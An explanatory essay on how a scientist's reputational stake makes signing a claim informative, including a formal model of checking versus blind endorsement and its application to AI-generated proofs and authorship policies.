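# Reputational stake and the value of endorsing a scientific claim

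## What it means to put a name behind a scientific claim

Scientists publish results under their own names, and readers consider those names when deciding what to believe. Few readers can repeat a paper's experiments or work through its proofs, so most rely on somebody's willingness to sign it. If the result proves wrong, colleagues will trust the signer's next one less. The standing a signer could lose this way is a *reputational stake*, and one argument about how science works is that a signature is worth something to a reader only because of this stake. AI systems that write proofs make this argument harder to apply, since people can now sign results they could not have produced themselves.

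*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, August 2026) shows the difficulty. It reports solutions to five problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and various collaborators. Padhi is the sole author, but Anthropic's language model Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the code that checked them. Padhi picked the problems, ran the computations, decided when to abandon a line of attack, and caught mistakes. By Padhi's account, a single university course in multivariable calculus was Padhi's entire mathematical background at the time. The proof of one of the theorems, about random walks inside a cone, draws on research-level probability theory.

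Padhi found every error the paper lists in Claude's output by comparing a result with a quantity already known from elsewhere, rather than by reading. Padhi does not describe the proofs as too hard to follow, but suppose that a signer in roughly this position cannot follow the central argument in full. What can a reader learn from the signature?

Padhi did a good deal of testing. After Claude had built a chain of five reductions, each checked only against the one before, a twenty-line script compared the end of the chain with seven exact values, and all seven agreed. Such tests can still miss errors. Elsewhere in the project, a pattern held for five values and failed at the sixth. Padhi therefore sorts the claims, which all appear under one name, into those with a complete proof, those that a computer confirmed by exact calculation, and those that only fit the data so far. Padhi also suggests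 that readers may want to weigh machine-checked claims differently from arguments in prose.

### Endorsing, producing and believing

An *endorsement* is a public act that presents a scientific claim as reliable, such as signing a paper as an author or vouching for the claim by name. The *endorser* is the person or organisation that puts their name behind the claim, whether or not they produced it.

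The sole author of a paper endorses everything in it. Co-authors put their names to the whole as well, but each of them may have worked on only a part. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, authors should be able to identify which colleague is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in the integrity of what the others contributed. So a signature could rest on trust in somebody else's work long before AI systems wrote proofs. Some medical journals also want a guarantor, one person who answers for the entire paper. (The corresponding author, whom readers easily mistake for a guarantor, has the humbler job of dealing with the journal.)

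Other endorsers have no part in the work. Some journals name the referees who recommended a paper, which lends it limited credit. Joubert and Riedlinger point out in *Integrity under pressure*, a 2026 editorial on invented references, that peer review was never meant to be a forensic audit of reference lists. Even thanking someone in a paper can suggest that they endorse it, so the ICMJE advises editors to have the corresponding author get written permission from everyone the paper thanks.

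Organisations endorse claims too. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported that the AI company OpenAI released ten results generated by its system in early August 2026. The company's statement, which Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reprinted to criticise it, attributed the arguments to the system and said of the proofs that "we take responsibility for their correctness". OpenAI thus endorsed the proofs but declined to be their author, as part of a wider dispute over whether an AI system can be an author. In November two organisations vouched for a proof they had not helped produce. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as millions of lines of Lean, a formal language for *machine-checked proofs*, in which a computer verifies every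 step. People could barely read it, but the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean declared their "full confidence" in it the next day, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Endorsing a claim is therefore different from producing it. Trombetti (2026) makes the closely related point that "generation is not verification" in *ProofForum*, which proposes a public site where mathematicians would examine AI-generated results. A number theory paper from September 2026, Freiberg's *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function*, shows the difference clearly. It improves a lower bound that four mathematicians had proved in the 1990s, and the new idea came from Claude. Freiberg checked the argument line by line, rewrote it, filled in the steps that Claude had compressed, and compared the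 theorems it relied on with the original papers. He takes responsibility for the argument as printed, but expressly not for the model's output.

Three days after the first session, Freiberg gave Claude the problem again with less source material, and Claude produced a different argument for a bound of the same order. Freiberg published both arguments but endorsed only the first. He included the second as a supplementary file and wrote that he had not verified it in detail and did not claim it was correct.

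Signers also vary in how much they vouch for. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) establishes how fast a certain random process mixes, with a proof that came out of several days of work with OpenAI's Codex. Its author checked the statement of the theorem, the overall architecture of the proof, the main reductions and how the parts depend on one another, and warned that audits by AI systems do not replace a human one. Akiyama (2026), in *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, relies on the proof checker for the correctness of the formal theorem, and remains responsible for the exposition, the citations, the disclosure of AI use and the decision to submit. Readers cannot tell from the bylines alone that Freiberg vouches for every line of an argument while Akiyama vouches mostly for the material around one.

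Endorsing a claim is also different from believing it. Freiberg has not put his name to Claude's second argument, though he may well think it is right. A junior co-author may sign a paper despite private doubts. Readers can see only whether someone has signed, so they need some reason to infer what that person believes.

### Reputation, signals and a used car

*Reputation* here means how reliable others expect someone's claims to be, based mostly on their past claims. The link between reputation and inference is easiest to see at a used-car lot.

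A dealer tells a customer that a car runs well. The dealer could say this just as easily about a bad car, so the customer learns very little. Economists call this *cheap talk*. If the dealer also promises to pay for all repairs in the first year, the promise will cost almost nothing on a sound car and a lot on a bad one, so a dealer who knows the cars has reason to make it only for the sound ones. This makes the promise a *costly signal*, an act that informs observers because it is more expensive, or less rewarding, for those who lack the quality it advertises. In a small town, the dealer may not need to put the promise in writing, because buyers talk to each other and a dealer who recommends a bad car will lose future customers.

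A car dealer might offer the same warranty on every car without inspecting any of them. Customers then cannot use the warranty to tell good cars from bad ones. This is called *pooling*, where good and bad cases come with the same signal.

Unlike the customer with the pooled warranty, who still gets the new gearbox paid for, a scientist who relied on a false theorem gets nothing back when its author loses standing. The author's stake helps that scientist only if it made the theorem more likely to be right or helped distinguish it from false ones.

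### When a signature carries information

A signature carries information in favour of a claim if the claim is more probable given the signature than without it. In symbols:

P(right | signed) > P(right)

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this depends on. It is simplest in the form of odds, the probability that the claim is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

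odds after seeing the signature = odds before × P(signed | right) / P(signed | wrong)

Everything turns on the last fraction, which compares how often the endorser signs right claims with how often the same endorser signs wrong ones.

The *source reliability*, p, is the share of unchecked claims from a given author, laboratory or AI system that are right. If an AI system produces 100 claims and 60 are right, p is 0.6. An endorser who signs all 100 signs right and wrong claims at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a reader should still give a signed claim a 60 per cent chance of being right. Another endorser signs 54 of the 60 right claims and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Those rates are 0.9 and 0.3, so the ratio is 3. The odds that a signed claim is right rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the chance rises from 60 to about 82 per cent.

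This calculation does not include the endorser's sincerity, hard work or fear of embarrassment. For a reader who already knows p, these matter only insofar as they change which claims the endorser signs or lead the endorser to fix wrong claims before signing them. A reader who does not know p might also learn something about the source from a careful person's willingness to sign its claims.

### The rules that require a human name

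Publishers and scientific societies have mostly responded to AI-generated work by insisting that a person stand behind it. ICMJE has four criteria for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
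- final approval of the version for publication
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The last criterion requires authors to make sure that questions get answered, but they need not be able to answer every one themselves. Chatbots cannot be authors under these rules because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) has since added a section on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which makes humans ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-generated content and ensuring that it is accurate.

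The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, has similar rules. ACM (2023) requires that authors be identifiable human beings, that they have made substantial intellectual contributions to "some components" of the work, and that they take full responsibility for all of it. This difference between "some" and "all" is deliberate, and any large collaboration depends on it. By June 2026, when the blog post *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) appeared, ACM had stopped asking authors to disclose AI help with writing, though they must still describe any use of AI in the research itself. Under the new text, quoted in the computing-education conference SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, all named authors are accountable for problematic content "regardless of the source". ACM reserves the right to reject or retract papers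 with such content, and the preprint server arXiv also has penalties.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) states that responsibility for the correctness of published results "remains exclusively with the human authors", however much of the work a machine did. A working group published it on 2 June, after a conference at Leiden University the previous autumn. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. The group also warned that AI systems produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. People who publish AI-assisted results are therefore answerable for errors they may have trouble finding.

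*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) argues that full responsibility "necessitates a complete understanding of all arguments". By that standard, nobody should sign a proof that they cannot follow. Neither the declaration nor *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) includes this condition. Pennock's review says that scientists who use these agents, which can carry out research on their own, owe careful oversight, accurate disclosure, and answers to questions from other scientists and the public.

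These rules settle who must answer for a paper, but not how a reader should revise a belief on seeing the name. If every published paper must carry a human name, the presence of a name cannot distinguish one published paper from another. Any information that signing gives a reader must then come from whose name it is, what that person says they checked, or which claims nobody was willing to sign.

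Accounts differ on what a name adds to a scientific claim. On one account, endorsers with standing to lose will check before they sign and will sign only what they believe, so their signatures help readers tell right claims from wrong ones. The main objection is that a stake doesn't help with this when endorsers cannot detect the errors, because they will sign right and wrong claims alike. Defenders of the signature can reply that such endorsers may still know how often a particular author, laboratory or AI system has been right, and can vouch for that record. A rival account relies on independent checks instead of names, whether by other people or by a proof checker. On another account, the signature is a personal assurance. The endorser takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and so gives the reader a reason to rely on it.

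## The argument that a stake makes an endorsement informative

The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed that AI-generated text should count as a proof only if it comes with a formal version that a computer can verify. Blanchard (2025) started a thread about the idea, *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, on an online forum for category theorists. Matteo Capucci, also a mathematician, thought the rule reasonable, even though it is stricter than the one mathematicians apply to each other. In a post of 12 November 2025 he gave two reasons for being more lenient with people, neither of which he thought applied to machines. People go through a training that readers know and trust, and "human mathematicians stake their reputation within a community in their publications".

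Capucci treats the stake as a partial substitute for checking. A reader can check a colleague's proof less closely because the colleague has something to lose if it fails. It isn't obvious why the prospect of one person's embarrassment should make a theorem more likely to be true, but it could do so in two ways.

### Selection and incentive

One is *selection*, in which people decline to sign what they think is wrong. Authors usually know things about their work that readers don't, for instance that they were never quite convinced by a key lemma, or that an experiment worked on one day out of three. If signing a mistake wouldn't hurt their reputation, they may sign anyway. If it would hurt their reputation badly, they will keep their names off the claims they doubt, and readers can infer from a signature that the doubts were small. Selection passes on what the endorser already knew, but adds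 no new evidence about the claim.

The other is *incentive*. People check because an error would damage their reputation. An endorser who has no opinion yet about a proof has a reason to spend a week reading it, and may find a gap and repair it. Without a stake, a mistake mostly harms other people, whereas a stake makes the person who could have prevented it bear some of the harm. When John Baez wrote in the same thread that nothing serious was likely to come of a mistake in one of his proofs, David Michael Roberts answered that it might have held up a postdoc's research programme for a couple of years.

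Checking a claim helps a reader only if the endorser acts on the findings. Endorsers can be selective even without an incentive to check, since a specialist may see at a glance that a result cannot be right.

### Why a free signature need not be cheap talk

The idea that a burden can sort people goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 described how employers could learn something about job applicants from their degrees even if the courses taught nothing useful. This works as long as studying is harder for less able people, who then decide a degree isn't worth the effort.

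Signing a paper takes the same few seconds whether the paper is right or wrong, so at that moment it looks like cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, such as "high" or "low", not its exact value. Even this requires the two to have sufficiently similar interests, which may not be true of a researcher who wants a publication and a reader who wants the truth.

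The signature has an advantage over the reports in that model, because readers may later find out whether the claim was right, and they remember who signed it. Signers lose reputation only if the claim turns out to be wrong, much as the car dealer's warranty is expensive only for a dealer who sells bad cars.

### A small model

Suppose that somebody asks an endorser to sign a claim, and that four things are true.

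- The claim is right with probability p, the reliability of its source.
- A check costs the endorser c in time and effort. If the claim is wrong, the check exposes the error with probability d, the *detection rate*. It never rejects a right claim.
- Signing earns the endorser B, in credit or career prospects.
- If a signed claim is wrong, the error surfaces with probability q, the *exposure rate*, and then costs the endorser L in lost standing.

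An endorser who signs without checking makes a *blind endorsement*. This brings in B for certain and risks the loss whenever the claim is wrong, so on average it is worth

B − (1−p)·q·L

An endorser who checks first pays c, signs if the check finds nothing, and otherwise walks away. The check finds nothing if the claim is right, which has probability p, or if the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability (1−p)(1−d). Checking is therefore worth

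[p + (1−p)(1−d)]·B − (1−p)(1−d)·q·L − c

Subtract the first expression from the second and most of the terms cancel. Checking beats signing blind when

(1−p)·d·(qL − B) > c

The first two factors together give the chance that there is an error and the check catches it. The bracket is what the endorser then saves by not signing, which is the expected loss qL minus the forgone benefit B. Checking is worthwhile if that chance multiplied by this saving exceeds the cost of the check.

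A stake makes an endorser selective only if qL, the expected reputational loss from signing a wrong claim, is larger than B, the benefit of signing. If B is larger, the endorser gains by signing even a claim they know to be wrong, and has no reason to check it. If qL is larger, the endorser will sign only if they believe the claim's probability of being right, r, is above 1 − B/(qL).

Readers who know that the endorser checks will expect to see a signature on every right claim and on a fraction 1−d of the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem,

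P(right | signed) = p / (p + (1−p)(1−d))

With the illustrative values p = 0.8, B = 1, q = 0.3, L = 10, c = 0.3 and d = 0.9, signing without checking is worth 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.40. Checking is worth 0.82 − 0.06 − 0.30, or 0.46, so the endorser checks. A reader who gave the claim an 80 per cent chance of being true before seeing the signature should now give it 0.8/0.82, or about 98 per cent.

A reader can learn from an endorsement without seeing the endorser's checks, as long as the reader knows roughly what the endorser stands to gain and lose and how good those checks are. This makes the argument attractive for science, where readers see many names and almost none of the work behind them.

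Neither B nor L appears in the formula for the reader's confidence, because the stake determines only whether the endorser checks. How informative the check is depends on the detection rate. Doubling L to 20 would therefore leave the reader's confidence at 98 per cent, unless the endorser could check more reliably by putting in more effort.

A stake can also be too large. In this example, the endorser signs blind if L is below about 9 and checks the claim first if L is higher. Above about 87, the endorser never signs, because even a checked claim has a small chance of being wrong. It is less clear that reputation makes real experts so timid. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, shows in a theoretical model that career concerns alone do not make experts play safe, provided that the safe option reveals nothing about their ability, that successes and failures stay on the record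 equally often, and that every gain in reputation is worth the same to a career. The model also predicts that well-regarded experts will take more risks if more failures stay on the record, because a failure counts for something in a career only if it is published. Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, keep more failures on the record.

The reliability of the source has an odder effect. The table keeps all the other values of the example and changes only p.

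| Source reliability (p) | Value of signing blind | Value of checking first | What the endorser does | Chance that a signed claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.10 | −0.14 | signs nothing | no signed claims |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.22 | checks | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.46 | checks | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 | signs blind | 90% |

When a source is right more than about 83 per cent of the time, its errors are too rare to be worth looking for, so the endorser stops checking. As a result, an endorsed claim from the most reliable source is less likely to be right than one from a source that is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

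Something like this can happen in a laboratory. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist who had been promoting apparently groundbreaking data that a postdoc turned out to have made up. Although the scientist had plenty to lose all along, they had stopped reviewing the postdoc's original data after some exciting early results, and they felt humiliated when the truth came out. The scientist also admitted wanting to believe the findings, a motive the model leaves out.

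Refusals are informative too. The endorser in the model turns away only wrong claims, so a claim that the endorser has examined and declined to sign is certainly wrong. In practice, many claims go unsigned because nobody had time to examine them. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, analyses how this affects the value of a journal's approval when expert referees can review only some of the submissions. The journal can reject the rest unread or put them through a less accurate automatic screen. Rejecting them keeps therate of good papers among those approved higher, but it also leaves more good papers unapproved, so approval makes less of a difference. In Fourie's main example, referees review a quarter of the papers, and the screen passes three quarters of the good papers it receives and a fifth of the bad ones. Rejecting the unread papers then makes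 approval more valuable than screening them does only if fewer than about 41 per cent of submissions are good. By the same reasoning, the value of a scientist's signature depends partly on how good the unsigned claims are.

### Where the loss comes from

The model takes L as given. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what such a loss must consist of. They studied firms whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy and cannot go to court afterwards. They assumed the most severe exposure possible, in which a firm that cheats one customer is known to all customers by the next period, and none trusts its promises of quality again.

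Even though cheating is always exposed, firms in their model cheat if the market is perfectly competitive. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and is not punished by losing them. Firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose exceed the one-off gain from cheating.

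Those future profits work like a bond, a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. For a scientist, the deposit is whatever a good name will bring in later, such as positions, grants, invitations and the benefit of the doubt from referees. Suppose a good name is worth 0.5 a year in the units of the worked example, and the endorser discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Losing it for ever is then a loss of 10, the value of L used above. An endorser with only five years left would lose about 2.2. With an exposure rate of 0.3, the expected loss is about 0.65, which is less than the benefit of signing, so this endorser would gain by signing a claim they knew to be wrong.

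In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) describes how people whose motives are uncertain become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also identifies situations in which they benefit from using that credibility to mislead others. So a long record of being right, which is usually the best evidence a reader has, also gives a person credibility that they may one day exploit.

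### Can self-interest stand in for character?

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1991 that incentives cannot fully replace trust in a scientist's character. As Rolin explains in *Trust in Science*, Hardwig held that scientist A can reasonably accept a claim on scientist B's word if A has grounds for thinking that B's own reasons are good. The strength of those grounds depends on whether B is honest, competent, conscientious, and able to judge how much B really knows. Hardwig considered the alternative, in which A assumes only that B is self-interested and that science rewards reliable people and punishes unreliable ones. He wrote that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions" and thought that better institutions could reduce the need to rely on character but not remove it.

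Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a 1987 analysis by Blais, who treated scientific testimony as a repeated game in which researchers reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. Blais argued that this tit for tat is stable and could explain how scientists cooperate. Hardwig objected that sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective. Karen Frost-Arnold added in 2013 that some researchers deal with each other only once, that some never discover that a colleague has misled them, and that junior researchers are in no position to retaliate. In Frost-Arnold's view, the self-interest account assumes that others will always detect and punish bad behaviour.

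The small model assumes neither. In the worked example only 30 per cent of errors surface, and checking is still worthwhile because the loss is ten times the benefit. The incentive to check depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. But if the exposure rate fell to 25 per cent, the same endorser would endorse without checking, so the reply to Hardwig depends on how often scientists are in fact punished for their errors.

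Machery defends self-interest differently, by separating trust from reliance. Someone who trusts scientists assumes that they have good reasons for what they report, while someone who relies on them assumes only that they are capable of having good reasons and are trying to, even if purely out of self-interest. A baseball manager, for example, relies on the best hitters even though they miss more often than they hit. Machery concludes that science can do without trust, but reliance is a weaker substitute, since a listener who merely relies on a speaker believes only that the claim might be true. The model can give the probability that it is true, if the reader knows the quantities that go into the calculation.

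An argument by Torsten Wilholt, which Rolin also discusses, is harder to answer. To accept a hypothesis, scientists must decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, which is partly a moral judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. In the worked example, the endorser will sign any claim that seems more than two-thirds likely to be right, because the endorser's own expected gains and losses balance at that point. A doctor or an engineer acting on the claim may need 99 per cent, but the endorser's payoffs give the endorser no reason to apply that standard. An endorser who cared about the people using the result would hold back in some cases where a purely self-interested one would sign.

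Rolin finds it most plausible that self-interest and character supplement each other, and Hardwig's list of virtues suggests what each might contribute. A large enough stake can substitute for honesty, because it makes people refuse to sign what they disbelieve, and for conscientiousness, because it makes them check. But it cannot make people competent or show them how competent they are, and if the detection rate is close to zero, no stake will make checking worth the effort.

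### Experts who want to look well informed

Hardwig doubted that self-interest was enough to keep scientists honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *Reputational cheap talk* that concern for reputation can itself make experts misreport, even if the truth always becomes known. In their model, an expert receives private evidence about a question and sends a report. An evaluator later learns the true answer, compares it with the report, and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert wants that opinion to be as high as possible, which seems to give them a good reason to report the evidence faithfully.

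Suppose, however, that everyone gives a conjecture a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that an expert of average ability reads the evidence correctly 70 per cent of the time. If this expert reads the evidence as showing that the conjecture is false, then by Bayes' theorem the expert should still give it a 79 per cent chance of being true. Reporting "false" would therefore probably make the expert look incompetent, so the expert reports "true". An expert who read the evidence as favouring "true" would report the same thing, so the evaluator learns nothing from the report. In this two-answer version of the model, experts can report honestly only if their readings are at least as reliable as the common opinion.

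When the evidence is finer-grained, experts can be completely honest only in special cases. In the main examples, they shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme report makes them look poorly informed. Evaluators who understand this are not misled on average, but they learn less than the expert knows. When experts know their own ability and evaluators expect them to report their evidence as it stands, abler experts still shade their reports, but less than others do.

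An endorser with the same motive might sign a result everyone expects despite private doubts, and decline to sign a surprising one they find convincing. Endorsements would then help readers least with the results they most need help judging.

The objection is weaker when a check gives a definite answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an expert will still report honestly if their evidence, whenever it is good, identifies the truth exactly, since any other report then has no chance of being right. A counterexample to a theorem is evidence of this kind. A mathematician who finds one can safely contradict the whole field, because anyone can verify it. The small model includes this condition by assuming that a check never rejects a right claim. That assumption fits mathematics better than it fits a clinical trial, where a careful reader may only suspect that the numbers look too neat.

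In an earlier working paper, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found that experts can credibly send at most two different messages, so they can convey which way their evidence points but not how strongly. This limit matters little for a signature, since people either sign or don't, but it prevents endorsers from credibly telling readers exactly how confident they are.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. Each ball in the experiment had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. In the informative urn, the core always matched the shell, while in the other urn the shell's colour did not help predict the core's. Before seeing the shell, a participant acting as the reporter chose either to report its colour honestly or to say "blue", the more common core colour, whatever the shell's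 colour. Another participant saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

When 80 per cent of the cores were blue, honesty could not be an equilibrium in theory, yet experienced reporters chose the honest plan 37 per cent of the time. When 60 per cent were blue, honesty could be an equilibrium, and they chose it 49 per cent of the time. The change was in the predicted direction, but about half the choices were still dishonest even though honesty paid slightly better. Reporters did learn to be honest in that setting when a computer that believed every report replaced the evaluator.

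The participants guessed the colours of balls for a few euros and had no careers to protect, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often scientists misstate their views. The differences between individuals may be more informative. About 41 per cent of the reporters misreported most of the time in both settings. Another 30 per cent were honest in both, even where it cost them money. Meloso and colleagues think this honesty may reflect an aversion to lying.

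## The argument that the signal fails when the endorser cannot detect errors

The endorser in the worked example catches nine errors in ten. That rate may be far too high for AI-generated work. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) describes an editors' panel at which one speaker warned that an AI-generated proof can be confidently written and still contain an error that authors and reviewers miss. We can model this by lowering the detection rate, d, from 0.9 to 0.2 and keeping every other value in the example the same.

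The gain from checking, (1−p)·d·(qL − B), is now 0.2 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.08. This is less than the 0.3 that a check still requires, so the endorser signs without checking, and the reader's confidence stays at 80 per cent. Even an endorser who checked out of conscience would turn away only a fifth of the wrong claims, which would raise the reader's confidence to 0.8/0.96, or about 83 per cent.

An endorser whose checks rarely find errors has no incentive to run them. Without checking, the endorser has no reason to doubt one claim more than another, and so cannot select the more reliable claims to endorse. The endorsement still looks the same to readers, because it carries the same name and puts the same reputation at risk.

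Raising the stake doesn't help. If L is below about 17, this endorser signs everything blind, and if it is higher, the endorser signs nothing. The stake most favourable to checking is the one at which a blind signature is worth exactly zero, where qL equals B/(1−p). At that stake, the condition for checking simplifies to

p·d·B > c

If this condition fails, no stake is large enough to make the endorser check. In the example, it fails whenever the detection rate is below 0.375.

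| Detection rate (d) | Stakes (L) at which the endorser checks | Chance that a claim signed after a check is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 9 to 87 | 98% |
| 0.5 | about 13 to 20 | 89% |
| 0.2 | none | 83%, if the endorser checked anyway |

Readers often face a mixture of endorsers. Suppose that half of them can catch nine errors in ten and do check, while the other half could catch only two in ten and sign without checking. Each half receives 100 claims, of which 80 are right. The first half sign the 80 right claims and 2 wrong ones, and the second half sign all 100. A reader who cannot tell the two groups apart should give any signed claim a chance of 160/182, or about 88 per cent, of being right. That figure is too low for claims signed by the careful endorsers and too high for the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem in markets for AI output, where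 buyers cannot reliably tell verified work from reckless work, and cheap unaudited products crowd out the good ones.

### A cost without knowledge

The signal fails when the endorser cannot detect errors, even though signing a wrong claim has a worse expected payoff than signing a right one. A right claim earns the endorser 1, while a wrong one earns 1 and carries an expected loss of 3. These payoffs resemble those of a costly signal, and an endorser who knew which claims were wrong would sign only the right ones.

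But the endorser can't tell which of the source's claims are wrong. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, so the endorser expects to lose 0.6 by endorsing any of them. The endorser therefore can't act on the difference between losing 0 on a correct claim and losing 3 on a wrong one.

A student in Spence's model who finds a course hard notices this while taking it and can drop out. But a scientist faces the consequences of a wrong signature only afterwards, perhaps years later, so they can affect the decision to sign only through what the scientist believes at the time. The same is true of the used-car dealer who inspects nothing.

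Signalling therefore requires private knowledge as well as a cost. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) describes Spence's condition as requiring that an observable action bring different net returns to people with different private characteristics, which lets them separate themselves. An endorser who cannot tell right claims from wrong ones has no private information that varies from claim to claim.

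Endorsers may still know how good they are at checking. Economists have studied contracts that exploit this knowledge. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), Alice offers a contract to Bob, who claims to be an expert but may be a charlatan. The contract screens out charlatans if no real expert would expect to lose by accepting it, but a charlatan with at least some possible beliefs would. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) shows that some contract can separate two experts even if one is only slightly better informed, though it assumes that the uninformed expert accepts a contract only if it pays even in the worst case.

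A large reputational stake could work in a similar way. If L is 20 in the example, an endorser with a detection rate of 0.2 loses 0.2 on average by signing without checking, and more by checking first, so does not sign. An endorser with a detection rate of 0.9 checks and gains 0.40. Only good checkers sign, so the reader can again be 98 per cent confident.

This is probably the best answer for someone who thinks the stake itself makes an endorsement informative, but it depends on endorsers knowing their own limits. Someone who catches two errors in ten but believes they catch nine will check, find little, and sign 96 claims in every 100, of which 16 are wrong. The stake must also grow as the source improves, because signing without checking becomes safer. To deter that, L must exceed about 17 when the source is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 333 when it is right 99 per cent of the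 time, which may be more than a scientist's whole career is worth.

### Many signatures, one reputation

AI systems also let one person sign far more papers. Suppose the first exposed error destroys a scientist's standing, so later errors do it no further harm. In the original example, the endorser's first blind signature carries a 6 per cent risk of this (0.2 × 0.3).

The fiftieth signature adds to the risk only if none of the other forty-nine ruins the endorser's reputation. If errors occur independently, the chance of that is 0.94⁴⁹, or about 5 per cent. So the fiftieth signature adds about a twentieth as much risk as the first, but earns the endorser just as much.

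Signing many claims blind can benefit an endorser even when signing one would not. At a stake of 20, one blind signature is worth −0.2 to the endorser, but ten together are worth about 0.8 if the endorser signs them all before any error surfaces. Bulk signing also weakens selection among people who know something. With the original stake of 10, someone who had already signed eighteen claims blind would gain by adding a nineteenth they knew was wrong.

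This effect is much weaker for careful endorsers. Someone who catches nine in ten errors before signing runs a risk of only about 0.7 per cent per signed claim, so the fiftieth signature still adds about 70 per cent as much risk as the first.

The dilution disappears if each exposed error damages the endorser's reputation separately. The fiftieth blind signature then has an expected loss of 0.6, like the first, and the expected total loss from fifty is 30 instead of about 9.5. Real reputations probably fall between these two cases. A second exposed error usually does some further damage, though perhaps less than the first, since colleagues who already distrust someone have less trust to withdraw. Readers who see one person endorse fifty difficult papers in a month also have evidence that the signer did not check them closely.

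### When AI supplies the effort

Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that authorship "functioned as a costly signal of seriousness", because a plausible paper took time, expertise and revision. AI has reduced the work of producing such a paper far more than the work of verifying it.

The clearest measurements of what happens to a signal of this kind come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it. Before ChatGPT appeared, a proposal one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, the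 same improvement was worth only $14.85.

Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. Among the people they hired, a better-tailored proposal no longer predicted a job finished with a five-star rating, as it once had. The time an applicant had spent still predicted success, but employers could not see it. When applicants used the platform's own AI writing tool, the proposals that took longer were less well tailored. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found on the same platform that the tool improved the letters of weaker writers most, which made them harder to tell apart from those of strong writers.

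To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Actual employers turned to track records instead, and the value they put on a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from $27.96 to $46.24. This is some support for reputation, which employers still valued after writing lost its value. But it may be a poor substitute, because in the estimates for the earlier market, reputation and everything else employers could observe about a worker, apart from the proposal, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

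Spending two minutes on a job application is very different from spending a year on a proof, and Achim models the scientific case more directly. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but an editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious it is. Weak researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate, so the editor can use scope to direct reviewers' time towards strong researchers. As work becomes easier to produce, it also becomes easier to imitate. The editor can respond by demanding still broader work, but reviewers then have to read all of it, and keeping a fixed gap between strong and weak submissions eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite supply provides.

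Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers volunteer their time according to how much they expect to contribute, so they may volunteer less, which would make matters worse. The harm comes from the editor's loss of information about quality, since easier production would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could observe quality directly. Achim assumes that AI does not make it easier for reviewers to supply their time, and shows that better checking tools would tend to increase verified knowledge.

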